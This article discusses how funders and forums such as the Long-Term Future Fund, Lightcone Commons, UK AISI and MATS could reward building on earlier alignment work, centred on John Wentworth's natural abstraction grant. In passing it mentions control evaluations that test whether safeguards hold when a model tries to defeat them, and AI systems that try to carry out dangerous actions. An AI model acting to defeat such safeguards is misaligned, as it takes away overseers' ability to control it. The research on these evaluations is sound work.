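# Funder and platform redesigns meant to reward building on earlier AI alignment work

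## Why do some researchers want funders and forums to reward building on earlier alignment work?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, including systems more capable than people. Some of it is experimental, with researchers training models, testing how they behave and adapting the training. The rest mainly uses arguments, definitions and mathematics to study questions such as what it would mean for a system to deceive its makers, or why systems built for different purposes might all end up seeking power. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, the researcher Adam Shimi (adamShimi, 2021) called the first kind applied research and the second conceptual research, and said the field needs both.

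The complaint that researchers rarely build on each other's work mostly concerns conceptual research, partly because of where people publish it. Applied papers can go to machine learning conferences, but in 2021 adamShimi observed that these conferences and the field's journals almost never took conceptual work, apart from some workshops. Ryan Carey, who was arguing at the time that conferences were becoming friendlier to safety research, conceded that two well-known papers were very hard to publish there: "Logical Inductors", on how a reasoner might assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims it cannot yet prove, and "AI safety via debate", which proposes having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Conceptual authors mostly write for two linked websites instead.

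### Two forums and a vote score

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started the discussion site LessWrong in 2009 as a place to learn to reason better. Oliver Habryka, who began rebuilding the site in 2017, recalled in *Lightcone Infrastructure* that it was basically dead by 2016. In 2018 the LessWrong team launched a second site, the AI Alignment Forum, for alignment researchers.

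The AI Alignment Forum restricts posting. According to its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, some 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Anyone else could submit a post, which appeared on LessWrong while they waited up to three days for a decision. The software also copies every Forum post to LessWrong, so most of this writing reaches LessWrong's readers.

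Karma is the vote score that helps decide how visible a post is on these sites. Readers vote posts up or down, and LessWrong asks them to upvote what they want to see more of. According to the scale that jimrandomh and other contributors set out on the site, an ordinary upvote adds one point, or two if the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong upvote adds between one and sixteen points, and only voters with 500,000 karma can add sixteen. The front page ranks posts by karma and age, so a well-liked post stays in view longer. An author's own karma is the sum of the points on their posts and comments, so popular authors' votes also count for more. Moderators also pick about three posts a week and email them to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

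The ranking does not depend on whether a post builds on an earlier one. A careful test of a three-year-old idea competes on equal terms with that week's new ideas, and the people who cared about the old idea may have moved on. A correction left as a comment under the old post probably does worse. One LessWrong user complained that late comments get few readers because most people look only at the top-scoring ones, although someone replied that the team might already have changed the comment order.

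The AI Alignment Forum's early users had some interest in earlier research. During the open beta, the team asked 34 of them to rate how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale of 1 to 5. The Forum reported average scores of 4.4 for new theoretical research, 4.2 for new machine learning research, and 3.7 for attempts to explain or summarise earlier research. The survey had no separate category for posts that test or correct an earlier one, and 34 early adopters are a small group to generalise from.

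### Who pays

Karma brings an author readers and standing, but money comes from an employer or a grant. For years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was an obvious place for researchers without an employer to apply. EA Funds, the organisation that housed it, counted more than 820 LTFF grants from 2017 on, worth just under $35 million in all, or a little over $42,000 each on average.

In 2026 the fund's managers decided to close it. About $2.8 million would go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The managers planned to distribute much of the $2.8 million through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where donors and paid evaluators each rank the projects they want funded. Donors who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how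 much they are giving away. EA Funds expected the platform's first round to pay out $15 million to $25 million.

Lightcone Commons belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Habryka, who rebuilt LessWrong, also served as an LTFF fund manager and started the Commons. One small group can therefore change how the forum ranks posts and influence where a good deal of grant money goes, though donors on the Commons keep control of their own giving.

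Larger institutions mostly fund organisations and university groups. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports the nonprofit Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant. Governments and AI companies also fund this work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads a coalition that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and has put £27 million into alignment research. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications and made 60 awards. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now carries a notice that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

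These funders' stated criteria lean towards new work. The Transformative AI Fund hopes to become the first stop for anyone starting something new, and UK AISI assessed applicants on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. Neither funder rules out proposals to test somebody else's idea, and a new organisation could well spend its first grant doing that. But the criteria give applicants a reason to present their work as new.

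### The claim that researchers do not stack

Nate Soares of MIRI complained in 2023 that alignment researchers do not "stack". If they did, a team with four times as many highly skilled researchers would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Instead, Soares saw each new person with the vision to lead a research programme push in a new direction. In Soares's view, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, do not speed up each other's programmes. Adding John Wentworth does little to speed up either of them, Adam Shimi does little for those three, and Vanessa Kosoy's work overlaps with none of the other four.

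Soares allowed that a leader sometimes finds one or two people who see the problem similarly enough to help, and might go twice as fast with good support staff. But Soares had tried a few ways to get several people capable of leading research to lead it in the same direction, and none had worked. If each path needs many years of its own (thirty in Soares's toy model), recruiting more leaders shortens the wait very little.

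Soares did not think anyone was doing anything particularly wrong. The space of possible approaches is enormous, and people's intuitions about it differ widely. Most people need an intuition to follow to make progress in research, so a newcomer with a promising one will usually pursue a new direction. Soares thought this was healthy, though he still saw it as a reason to worry about time. He compared it to how mathematics and physics grew, with individuals exploring on their own and later generations following those who had found something good.

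One LessWrong commenter accepted most of this, but attributed the lack of stacking partly to the culture of the two forums as well as mostly to the nature of the subject. The commenter argued that alignment researchers' understanding of agency and predictive systems could have advanced several years faster if they had built on the work of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist known for a theory of the brain as a system that predicts its own inputs. Instead, the commenter said, they reinvented the ideas and formalized them in their own way, because that is more fun and earns more karma. Academic venues push authors the other way, because a researcher who could have built on existing work and did not will have trouble publishing, even if the reinvented version is a little more elegant.

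The commenter gave no figures, so the point about karma is one participant's impression, and at least one other saw it differently. In a separate discussion of MIRI-style research, a forum user complained that the site rewards people much more for finding flaws in someone else's paradigm than for proposing a useful new one. If that is right, karma already rewards hostile attention to earlier work, but not work that improves the earlier ideas.

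### Why the explanation matters for redesign

If Soares is right about the cause, researchers start new agendas because they can't see how to make progress in any other direction. Paying them to continue Christiano's programme, or Kosoy's, would not give them the intuition needed to advance it. They might decline, or take the money and produce competent work that follows the form of the earlier programme without getting it much further. Soares's own failed attempts at coordination are some evidence for this, though they were one person's efforts and Soares said that others might succeed.

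If the commenter is right, a researcher who could either develop an existing idea or rebuild it under new names might choose the second because more people will read it. A grant, a prize or a citation rule could change that choice. But changing incentives can fix only the part of the problem that incentives caused, which the commenter thought was the smaller part. Academic habits also have little influence on conceptual authors while academic venues reject their work.

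Funders can pay for extensions, which are a more modest goal than Soares's stacking. An extension tests, formalizes, corrects, generalizes or refutes an earlier idea that it names. For example, Finite Factored Sets, a piece of mathematics by Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, starts from Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect. adamShimi described it as keeping much of Pearl's work while arguing that parts were missing and some assumptions unwarranted. A field could produce many more extensions and still not finish any sooner if they build on ideas that don't help solve its problem.

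A framework is a new set of concepts or a new research agenda for thinking about alignment. For example, Embedded Agency, by Garrabrant and Abram Demski, organises a family of problems around the fact that a real AI system is part of the world it reasons about. Some work is both a framework and an extension. Finite Factored Sets corrects Pearl but is also a new framework, so a funder who wanted to pay only for extensions would have to decide whether to fund it.

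Money, researcher time and attention spent on extending earlier work can keep new lines of work from starting. Suppose the Transformative AI Fund reserved $250,000 of its seed grant of about $1 million for testing old ideas. EA Funds thinks a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs, so the reserve could prevent as many as ten pilots. The number would be lower if other donors funded some of them. The effect also depends on how scarce money is. EA Funds expects much more funding soon, but Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major donors' wealth is heavily exposed to AI, which would make funding fall quickly in a crash. If money is plentiful, extension mainly takes researchers' time away from new work.

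### The proposals

People in and around the field have suggested six changes, which act at different points between having an idea and getting paid for it.

- Grants for testing or formalizing an idea that already exists, so that an applicant does not need an agenda of their own.
- Longer grants for independent researchers, who could then stay with one line of work without pitching a new project every few months. These would mostly help people continue their own ideas.
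- Prizes and bounties whose entries must advance a specified earlier post, paper, problem or agenda.
- Payment for reviews of old posts, written long enough afterwards for readers to judge whether the idea held up.
- A required related-work section, in which authors explain how a post differs from what others have already written.
- A peer-reviewed journal for alignment research, such as the one whose founders announced their plans in *An Alignment Journal*.

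For each proposed redesign, it matters whether anyone has tried it, what happened, and what it would displace. A funder may run a programme for years without publishing what the grantees produced, so the results of a trial may be unknown. An untried proposal needs a pilot, but when a trial has taken place and the results are missing, it would be cheaper to find out what the grants produced than to run a new one.

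## What happens when grants pay for testing or formalizing an existing idea?

A grant for testing or formalizing starts from an already published claim. The applicant explains which experiment would count for or against it, or which exact statement a proof would have to establish. The funder pays for that work and can check afterwards whether the test took place.

Funders can also do this in looser ways. The easiest grant to arrange pays a researcher to continue their own idea. A grant to test someone else's idea is closer to what people want when they complain that alignment work doesn't build on earlier work, but it needs an applicant who thinks that idea is worth months of work. A funder can also publish a list of research directions and let applicants propose projects within it.

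The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) payout report covers a spring 2021 round of 27 grants totaling $1,650,795. Five of them at least partly funded work to test, formalize or clarify existing ideas.

| Recipient | Amount | Work | Whose idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | $35,000 | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis | Wentworth's |
| Alexander Turner | $30,000 | Formalizing how an AI system could avoid side effects | Mostly Turner's |
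| David Reber | $3,273 | Extending a design for a cautious AI agent | Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's |
| Adam Shimi | $60,000 | Formalizing what it means for a system to pursue goals, among other things | Several authors' |
| David Manheim and colleagues | $80,000 | Mapping and clarifying arguments about AI risk | Many authors' |

These five grants total about $208,000, or an eighth of the round. That overstates the funding for testing or formalizing existing ideas, because Shimi's and Manheim's grants also covered other work. Only Reber's grant, by far the smallest, paid for extending a particular design by other people.

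### The Wentworth grant

Wentworth, an independent researcher, wanted to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, for most physical systems, a short summary captures nearly everything about the system that matters far away. For example, a box of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, but you need only a few numbers, such as its temperature and volume, to predict how it will affect things outside the box. People's everyday concepts, such as trees and cars, are supposed to be summaries of this kind, so many different kinds of mind, including AI systems, should arrive at roughly the same ones.

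This matters for alignment because people care about trees and other people, and hardly ever about the positions of particles. If AI systems learned roughly the same concepts as people, designers could specify what they want much more easily. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, split the hypothesis into three claims and proposed an experiment for each:

- **Abstractability.** Simulate a realistic system in detail and check whether a few numbers capture the information that matters at a distance.
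- **Human compatibility.** Check whether those summaries match concepts that people recognise.
- **Convergence.** Train AI models in a simulated environment with known abstractions, then look for the same abstractions inside the models.

The eventual goal was a tool that Wentworth compared to a thermometer. Researchers would point it at the real world and see whether it returned objects and concepts that people recognise.

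Four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher and guest manager that round, wrote the justification. Hubinger thought that understanding abstractions would help researchers see how AI models work inside. The work was also relevant to whether AI systems might turn out aligned more or less by default, though Hubinger did not expect Wentworth's analysis to settle that. Hubinger thought researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure", and would have supported Wentworth even if the project had not seemed exciting. Garrabrant and Demski also wanted the work to continue.

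The managers described the grant in one place as testing an empirical claim and in another as developing tools to test it. Neither description included a result that would count against the hypothesis. Someone who later reviewed Wentworth's introductory post for LessWrong also wanted to know what would count as success or failure.

### What Wentworth and others published afterwards

Wentworth gave the project six months. In his September 2021 update, published under the same title, he reported that he had not been able to run any of the three experiments. All three depended on working out which information survives at a distance, and calculating this directly is far too slow for any system of realistic size. He already had a method for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, and had hoped to treat more complicated systems as linear over small regions.

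That plan failed because small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow until they wipe out almost all information except conserved quantities such as total energy. Wentworth realised that nobody can tell by looking at a small region which information will disappear, so he went back to theory.

Wentworth produced two results. The first, which he named the Telephone Theorem after the children's game, is that information travelling outwards through a system either survives perfectly or eventually vanishes. It survives only through quantities that are exactly equal from one place to the next. The second result generalised an old theorem in statistics and suggested a compact way to represent abstractions in a computer. Wentworth thought he was very close to a program that could take in a simulation and return its natural abstractions.

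Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) did some of the checking. In *Natural Abstractions*, they wrote formal proofs of both theorems and criticised the agenda's progress, its relevance to alignment and Wentworth's research methods. Wentworth agreed with at least one of their points, that the theorems concerned infinite limits while real abstractions occur in finite systems.

By 2025 Wentworth was working with David Lorell, and the theory had a cleaner core. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever explanation Bob uses. They proved that her variable has to meet two conditions:

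- **Mediation.** Once you know the variable, the separate parts of the observations tell you nothing more about each other.
- **Redundancy.** Any one part of the observations is enough to work out the variable.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. You can estimate it from any one chunk of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from a distant one.

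The proof is short for two observations, X and Y. Bob's variable has to satisfy mediation, so X and Y are independent once you know it. Alice can work out her variable from X alone or from Y alone, and she gets the same answer. Given Bob's variable, those two answers are independent but always equal, so they can't vary, and Bob's variable must determine Alice's. The redundancy condition is also necessary, because Bob could use X or Y as his variable, and Alice's would have to be a function of each one alone. Wentworth and Lorell showed that these results still hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

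### A failed proof and its repair

Their paper uses deterministic natural latents, which the observations determine completely. Earlier work used stochastic ones, which can also contain random noise. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that a deterministic natural latent exists wherever a stochastic one does, so that the theory of deterministic latents would also cover the stochastic cases. They offered a bounty and, after four months, posted a proof in August 2025 as *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They calculated that the deterministic latent's error would be at most about nine times the stochastic one's.

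That October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in the proof. Lorell soon proved a related result with a different measure of error, but the original problem stayed open. When Wentworth and Lorell posted *Natural Latents* online, they had said the proof now let them use deterministic latents without losing generality. They added a note that the proof had a fatal flaw. The theorem about Alice and Bob did not depend on that proof.

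In August 2026 Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, announced a new proof after about a month of work with AI models. Lorell wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For any two finite observations X and Y and any stochastic variable Λ, there is a deterministic variable Γ such that:

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ 1771 × [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)]

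I(X;Y|Γ) is the information X and Y still share once you know Γ, and H(Γ|X) is the uncertainty about Γ that remains once you know X. Each side of the inequality therefore adds up how far a variable is from satisfying mediation and redundancy. The constant of 1771 is much worse than the failed proof's constant of nine, although Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true value is around two.

Readers started improving the result almost at once. One had already independently formalized the same conjecture and used Lorell's proof to settle that version. Contributors lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96, and one reported that it can't go below about 1.948. Another extended the result to any number of observations. A counterexample from an AI model ruled out a stronger version of the conjecture.

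The wider agenda has attracted a few other people. One, in *Contrapositive Natural Abstraction*, called Wentworth's work an opportunity for stacking, but later moved on to other things. Another posted an alternative proof of the Alice and Bob theorem in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*. The research group Dovetail lists a theory of abstraction among its directions and cites Wentworth in *Convergence of abstractions*. The area is still small, with the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers according to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of safety research.

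### How much did the grant do?

The mathematics has advanced considerably, but Wentworth has not built the thermometer. Wentworth and Lorell cite other researchers' experiments as evidence that separately trained neural networks end up with similar internal representations.

The theorems also leave open the main objection that readers raised in 2021. Commenters on Wentworth's introductory post pointed out that cultures and academic fields use different concepts, and one cited traditional Polynesian navigators, whose spatial concepts baffled Western anthropologists. Another separated the claim that useful abstractions exist from the stronger claim that each situation has a unique set. Only the stronger claim would make alignment much easier. Wentworth replied that people may use different natural abstractions, but that these are distinct enough that nobody would confuse two of them. The later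 theorems support part of this, since any two natural latents for the same observations must be functions of each other. They don't establish that human concepts, let alone human values, are natural latents.

The wording of the grant probably made little difference. Wentworth had already written several posts on abstraction and was extending his own idea, and Hubinger would have funded him for almost any project. The money may have bought six months of concentrated work, and Wentworth produced the Telephone Theorem in that time. It's much harder to credit a $35,000 grant with results from four and five years later, when he had a collaborator and the theory looked quite different.

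A reader who commented in 2021 had earlier pursued a very similar idea about shared concepts, but "wasn't sure of how exactly to test it" and did not get far. A grant to work out a test might have helped that person more than it helped Wentworth, who already had a plan.

### Grants for other people's ideas

Of the grants in the round, Reber's $3,273 came closest to paying for a test of someone else's claim. Cohen and colleagues had designed an AI agent that acts cautiously when it is unsure about the world, and had proved certain guarantees for it. Reber planned to build a working demonstration with Cohen's help. Hubinger suspected that the guarantees would not hold in deep learning, the method behind modern AI systems. The fund paid anyway, partly because Cohen had a good record and partly because Reber would learn from the project and needed little money. Even for this grant, much of the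 case rested on trust in the idea's originator. It is unclear whether Reber finished the demonstration or what it showed.

Manheim's group aimed to rewrite unclear arguments about AI risk so that academics could examine them. Habryka found the plan rather vague but trusted Manheim, who had read a terse post by Garrabrant on Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it) and then written a paper on the subject with him. Habryka had cited this in favour of an earlier grant in 2019. The LTFF had therefore already rewarded someone, in a small way, for building on another person's post, though after the fact and as one consideration among several.

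There is no clear case of a funder choosing a conceptual alignment post and paying someone other than its author to test it. One may exist among the LTFF's many grants, but the idea still belongs among the untried proposals.

### Calls that list directions

Larger funders have mostly chosen broad subjects rather than individual claims to test. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million. Some areas cited particular earlier work. The area on control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold when a model tries to defeat them, cited papers on AI debate and on AI systems that criticise each other's answers. An applicant could propose to attack one of these methods. But the call also asked for moonshots, and there seems to be no public count of how many awards extended earlier work.

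According to the UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK AISI's Alignment Project awarded £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries, and OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that money. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions, so about one application in thirteen succeeded.

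The programme's priority questions are very broad. UK AISI asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Almost any alignment project could fit under one of these, and UK AISI welcomes applicants who have never worked on the subject. Grantees can get regular advice from a UK AI Security Institute researcher, who could point them to earlier work, but the questions don't require them to use it. One of the three winning projects Griffin highlights, "Scientist AI", is the nonprofit LawZero's own initiative. UK AISI announced the awards only in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

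Outside AI, the Dutch research council, NWO, started a pilot programme in 2016 that set aside €3 million over three years for repeating influential earlier studies, at first in the social sciences and health research. Researchers could reanalyse the original data or collect new data. An experimental paper comes with a method to repeat, but a conceptual alignment post usually doesn't, so a funder might first have to pay somebody to devise a test. Wentworth spent six months on that stage and did not finish it.

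### What these grants displace

When a grant lets people continue their own ideas, it may displace very little, since many of them would have carried on anyway if they could afford to. Hubinger did not think AI safety was short of money in 2021, and he expected that the fund could raise more for good projects. If he was right, the $35,000 for Wentworth probably did not prevent anyone else from getting a grant.

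Grants for work on other people's ideas use up time that researchers might have spent on their own. When Habryka first funded Turner in 2019, he doubted that Turner's approach would solve the central problems, and said that without endorsements from other researchers he would have feared drawing attention away from better approaches. A year later he argued more generally that it is usually more valuable to pursue a promising approach that many people doubt than one that everyone already likes, because other people will probably take care of the popular one. A funder that lists well-regarded directions may therefore pay for work that would have happened anyway.

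Researchers had much the same argument about Open Philanthropy's call. One wanted more work on methods such as MONA, which trains an AI system on an overseer's approval of each step instead of on long-run results. Another preferred more ambitious ideas and doubted that further refinement would help, because AI companies would adopt such an obvious fix themselves if they needed it. The first replied that a company that waited for problems to appear before trying MONA would do it badly, and would do much better if there had already been plenty of trial and error. If that's right, the refinement has to start before companies have a reason to fund it.

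Work on an existing idea can also drift away from the question that made the idea important. Wentworth planned to test a claim about the real world but ended up proving theorems for several years, mostly because that was where he could make progress. One of the people who helped extend Lorell's result in 2026 said they had used a great many AI tokens on it despite doubting that it mattered much to the natural abstractions agenda. AI tools did most of that work, so it took little human time. In 2025, without a working proof to build on, Wentworth and Lorell had spent most of four months on the same problem.

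## Would longer grants for independent researchers lead them to continue lines of work?

Wentworth's six-month grant ended before he had run any of the experiments he had planned. Ryan Carey has argued on the Effective Altruism Forum for paying people over much longer periods. The forum is the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the philanthropic money for alignment research.

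Carey had heard that organisations and individuals with substantial track records still applied for one year of funding at a time, because funders refused to commit for longer or applicants assumed they would refuse. The LTFF asked for as few applications as possible, but for an established organisation that meant one a year. Grants of about twelve months seemed to be the norm for individuals, even very capable ones. Carey suggested grants of two to five years.

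Some of the reasons for longer grants were administrative, because grantees would write fewer applications, evaluators would read fewer, and researchers could plan further ahead. But Carey gave the most weight to security, which people value more as they get older, especially if they want children. Carey thought grantmakers might overlook this because they generally have permanent jobs. A funder could also promise some grantees several years of money at little financial risk, because they had gone years without a refusal and would probably return anything they didn't need.

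Whether longer grants would keep independent researchers on one subject depends on how short grants affect their choice of work. Carey did not claim that longer grants would have this effect.

### Why a researcher might change subject at renewal

Suppose a researcher has twelve months of funding and hopes to get the next twelve through Lightcone Commons. Applications close two months before recommendations are announced, and funders then have two months to send the money. To be sure of avoiding a gap in funding, the researcher has to apply by the end of month eight. If the work is a careful test of an old idea, there may be nothing to report by then except that the test is harder than it looked. A new idea has no failures yet and is easier to describe in a paragraph. An evaluator with many applications to read might prefer the new idea, and a researcher who expects that might drop the test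 or never start it.

The idea that longer grants would lead independent researchers to continue lines of work is only a hypothesis. Nobody seems to have compared what alignment researchers proposed at renewal with their earlier work, although EA Funds' public grants database would be enough for a first attempt.

Advice to applicants gives the hypothesis some support. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), Wentworth told readers that the field needed people with new ways of framing its problems, because the current ones weren't enough. He advised them to identify the most important problems and work out how to solve them. He expected the objection that minor contributions matter too, but didn't argue the point because he was writing for people who didn't want to make minor contributions. Wentworth was a grantee, not a grantmaker, and nobody at the LTFF had endorsed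 his account.

The way the LTFF judged applications may instead have encouraged researchers to continue a line of work. According to Wentworth's summary of Habryka's view, successful applicants usually had a clear application, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or public writing that showed a grasp of the problem and a real strategy. Someone who has spent a year on one subject has more to show for that subject than for a new one. A fund manager like Hubinger, who backed people on their records, also gives them little reason to look for a new idea to propose.

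The histories of three grantees don't settle the question. Alexander Turner received $30,000 in 2020 to study when AI systems would seek power, the 2021 grant for work on side effects, and $31,500 in 2022 to top up a fellowship. In 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for a year's work on interpretability and on shard theory, an account of how training gives an AI system its values. Turner changed subject, but apparently not to please the evaluator, Habryka, who disagreed quite strongly with most of the directions Turner had chosen. Habryka recommended the money anyway, because the work was good and had shown Habryka to be at least partly wrong about one of those directions.

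Wentworth also lived on a series of grants, and he kept working on abstraction for years. Vanessa Kosoy's funding was closer to what Carey wanted. After a grant of similar size in late 2020, the LTFF gave Kosoy $100,000 for half of a two-year stipend, and MIRI paid the other half. The money supported Kosoy's own programme, the learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy probably would have kept working on it with one-year grants too, though perhaps with more worry.

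### What reapplying costs

Wentworth reported that each application took about a day of attention and that decisions usually came in about a month. The LTFF's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. At a day per application, a researcher who received one three-year grant instead of three one-year grants would save about two days of work on applications.

Before a first application, a researcher has to read widely, choose a strategy and explain it in public posts. Wentworth thought this might take a newcomer with a background like his a few months. But researchers in a field without shared methods have to write those posts anyway if they want anyone to engage with their work, and they don't have to repeat all of this work at each renewal.

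Waiting for a funding decision is probably worse for researchers than writing the application. One person who applied in April 2023 wrote that they had received no answer after four months and two emails, and the fund apologised. A researcher in that position has to decide whether to look for a job. Longer grants would make this happen less often, but so would faster replies. The Commons has made reapplying somewhat easier without lengthening any grants, since its form has four required sections and applicants can edit their applications after submitting them.

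A long grant also commits the funder before anyone knows whether the work is good. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) suggests that funders may keep grants short partly to learn about risky projects in stages. Carey's proposal avoids some of this problem because it concerned people whose records a funder could already judge. It would be a much worse policy for newcomers. EA Funds expects most of the Transformative AI Fund's early-stage grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. Tripling the length of all these grants would triple the money spent on the ones that fail.

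### What the LTFF could afford to promise

The LTFF could not have afforded to commit to long grants in 2023, even if its managers had agreed with Carey. It averaged 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. It spent about $1 million a month that spring, and on July 3 it had $992,870 in reserve, enough for roughly one more month. The managers had already raised their standard at the end of 2022, which would have ruled out 28% of the grants they made earlier that year. In 2023 they also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met the new standard.

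In July 2023, Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported that grantmakers, after years of struggling to find enough good people to fund, had within a month or two begun struggling to find the money. Wentworth guessed that applicants who asked for less might now do better, which would put anyone seeking three years of funding at a disadvantage. One commenter calculated that the LTFF's median AI safety grant in 2022 was $19,000, compared with $239,000 at Open Philanthropy.

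The LTFF later estimated that $1 million paid for about ten person-years of work, so its reserve that summer could have supported ten researchers for one year or three researchers for three years. A year of research costs the same either way, but a fund that makes three-year grants needs the money at the start, or needs grantees to believe it will have the money later. The LTFF's reserve covered one month's spending, so it would have had trouble convincing them.

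The LTFF still had money to give away when it closed in 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained in *Closing the LTFF* that other grantmakers had moved into the area and that the managers had more valuable things to do. Grants to individuals had also caused legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund, and these had influenced which grants Parikh would consider. He doubted that evaluators' hours would be the largest bottleneck as billions of dollars arrived, which weakens one of Carey's administrative reasons. But the closure strengthens the argument about security, because a researcher counting on an LTFF renewal in 2026 had to find another funder, while one who had already received several years' money could have carried on.

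The successors don't obviously offer longer grants. The Transformative AI Fund expects to make grants below $150,000, and rarely any above $300,000. At $100,000 a year, $150,000 lasts eighteen months and $300,000 lasts three years. The Commons lists no maximum grant length, and a donor there could pay for several years at once. But its donors can come and go between rounds, so nobody can promise a grantee the same money next time.

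### Fellowships with an extension

The largest experiment with longer support has happened in training programmes. MATS pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors for about three months, then lets some continue in an extension phase. The extension gives them more time, but they don't necessarily use it to build on other people's work. In spring 2024 it lasted four months. Fifty fellows applied and 36 were accepted, based on a mentor's endorsement, a research plan and funding they had secured themselves, generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy.

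Almost all the MATS fellows who applied for a few more months did so because they wanted to continue their research. They felt ten weeks had been enough to build momentum but not to finish anything publishable. Nobody left early, and about 75% published a paper, forum post or codebase. Fellows were evenly split on whether they had missed, met or exceeded their goals. This is fairly good evidence that a few more months let people finish what they have started. However, MATS had no comparison group and accepted the applicants with the most promising mentors and plans.

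MATS heard from 18 of them about five months after the extension. Six were doing independent research, four were working towards a PhD, and three had not found work. Most of those considering independent research worried about how stable it was. MATS recorded the kind of job each person had, but not whether they were still working on the same problem.

MATS has since lengthened the extension to between six and twelve months and now funds it itself, paying fellows a stipend of $7,680 a month. It estimates that extensions make up about 60% of the total time people spend in the programme. According to its *Autumn 2026* programme page, MATS has recently accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for an extension. It chooses them by mentor endorsement and a double-blind review of their work from the first twelve weeks. About three-quarters of all fellows continue. The *Summer 2026* cohort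 had places for 120, so about 90 fellows will continue if that share holds.

These fellows are more likely than a lone grantee to continue somebody else's line of work, because most begin on a project they developed with a mentor. They become more independent as the programme goes on. MATS counts about 80% of its alumni as working directly in AI safety or security, but that figure could include someone who moved from interpretability to governance to a start-up, so it doesn't measure whether alumni continue a line of work.

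One anecdote in the 2024 retrospective is more relevant to building on earlier work than any of the numbers. New fellows were trying to extend a previous fellow's project, but at first nobody told them they could talk to that person. MATS estimated that an introduction would have saved them several weeks. These fellows already wanted to extend earlier work, but they needed contact with the person who had done it.

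A PhD is the most common way to get several years of funding, and it comes with a supervisor and a thesis, which keep a student on one subject. Independent researchers have neither. Apart from half-salaries like Kosoy's, no programme seems to have given them multi-year support on any scale, so Carey's version of the idea is still almost untried in alignment.

### What happened when biologists got longer funding

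Biomedical science offers a better test of the premise. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, mostly gives scientists grants for specific projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private US foundation, picks scientists and lets them decide what to work on.

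| | NIH project grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length | Three years | Five years, usually renewed at least once |
| What it pays for | A particular project | A person |
| First review | Like any other | Lenient |
| If renewal fails | Money stops | Two years of reduced funding |

HHMI did review scientists leniently after their first term. It ended 15.5% of appointments at that point and 28% of the remainder after the second term. A scientist's recent papers predicted the second decision but not the first.

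The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, who still needed NIH grants to run their laboratories. The groups differed from the start, so Azoulay and colleagues dropped the people with no close counterpart, leaving 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, and measured how each person's output changed from before the appointment to after.

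HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 97% more papers in the most-cited 1% of their field. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least successful paper from before the appointment. This increase in unsuccessful papers is hard to explain if HHMI was only choosing people who were about to do well, and it suggests that the scientists were taking bigger risks.

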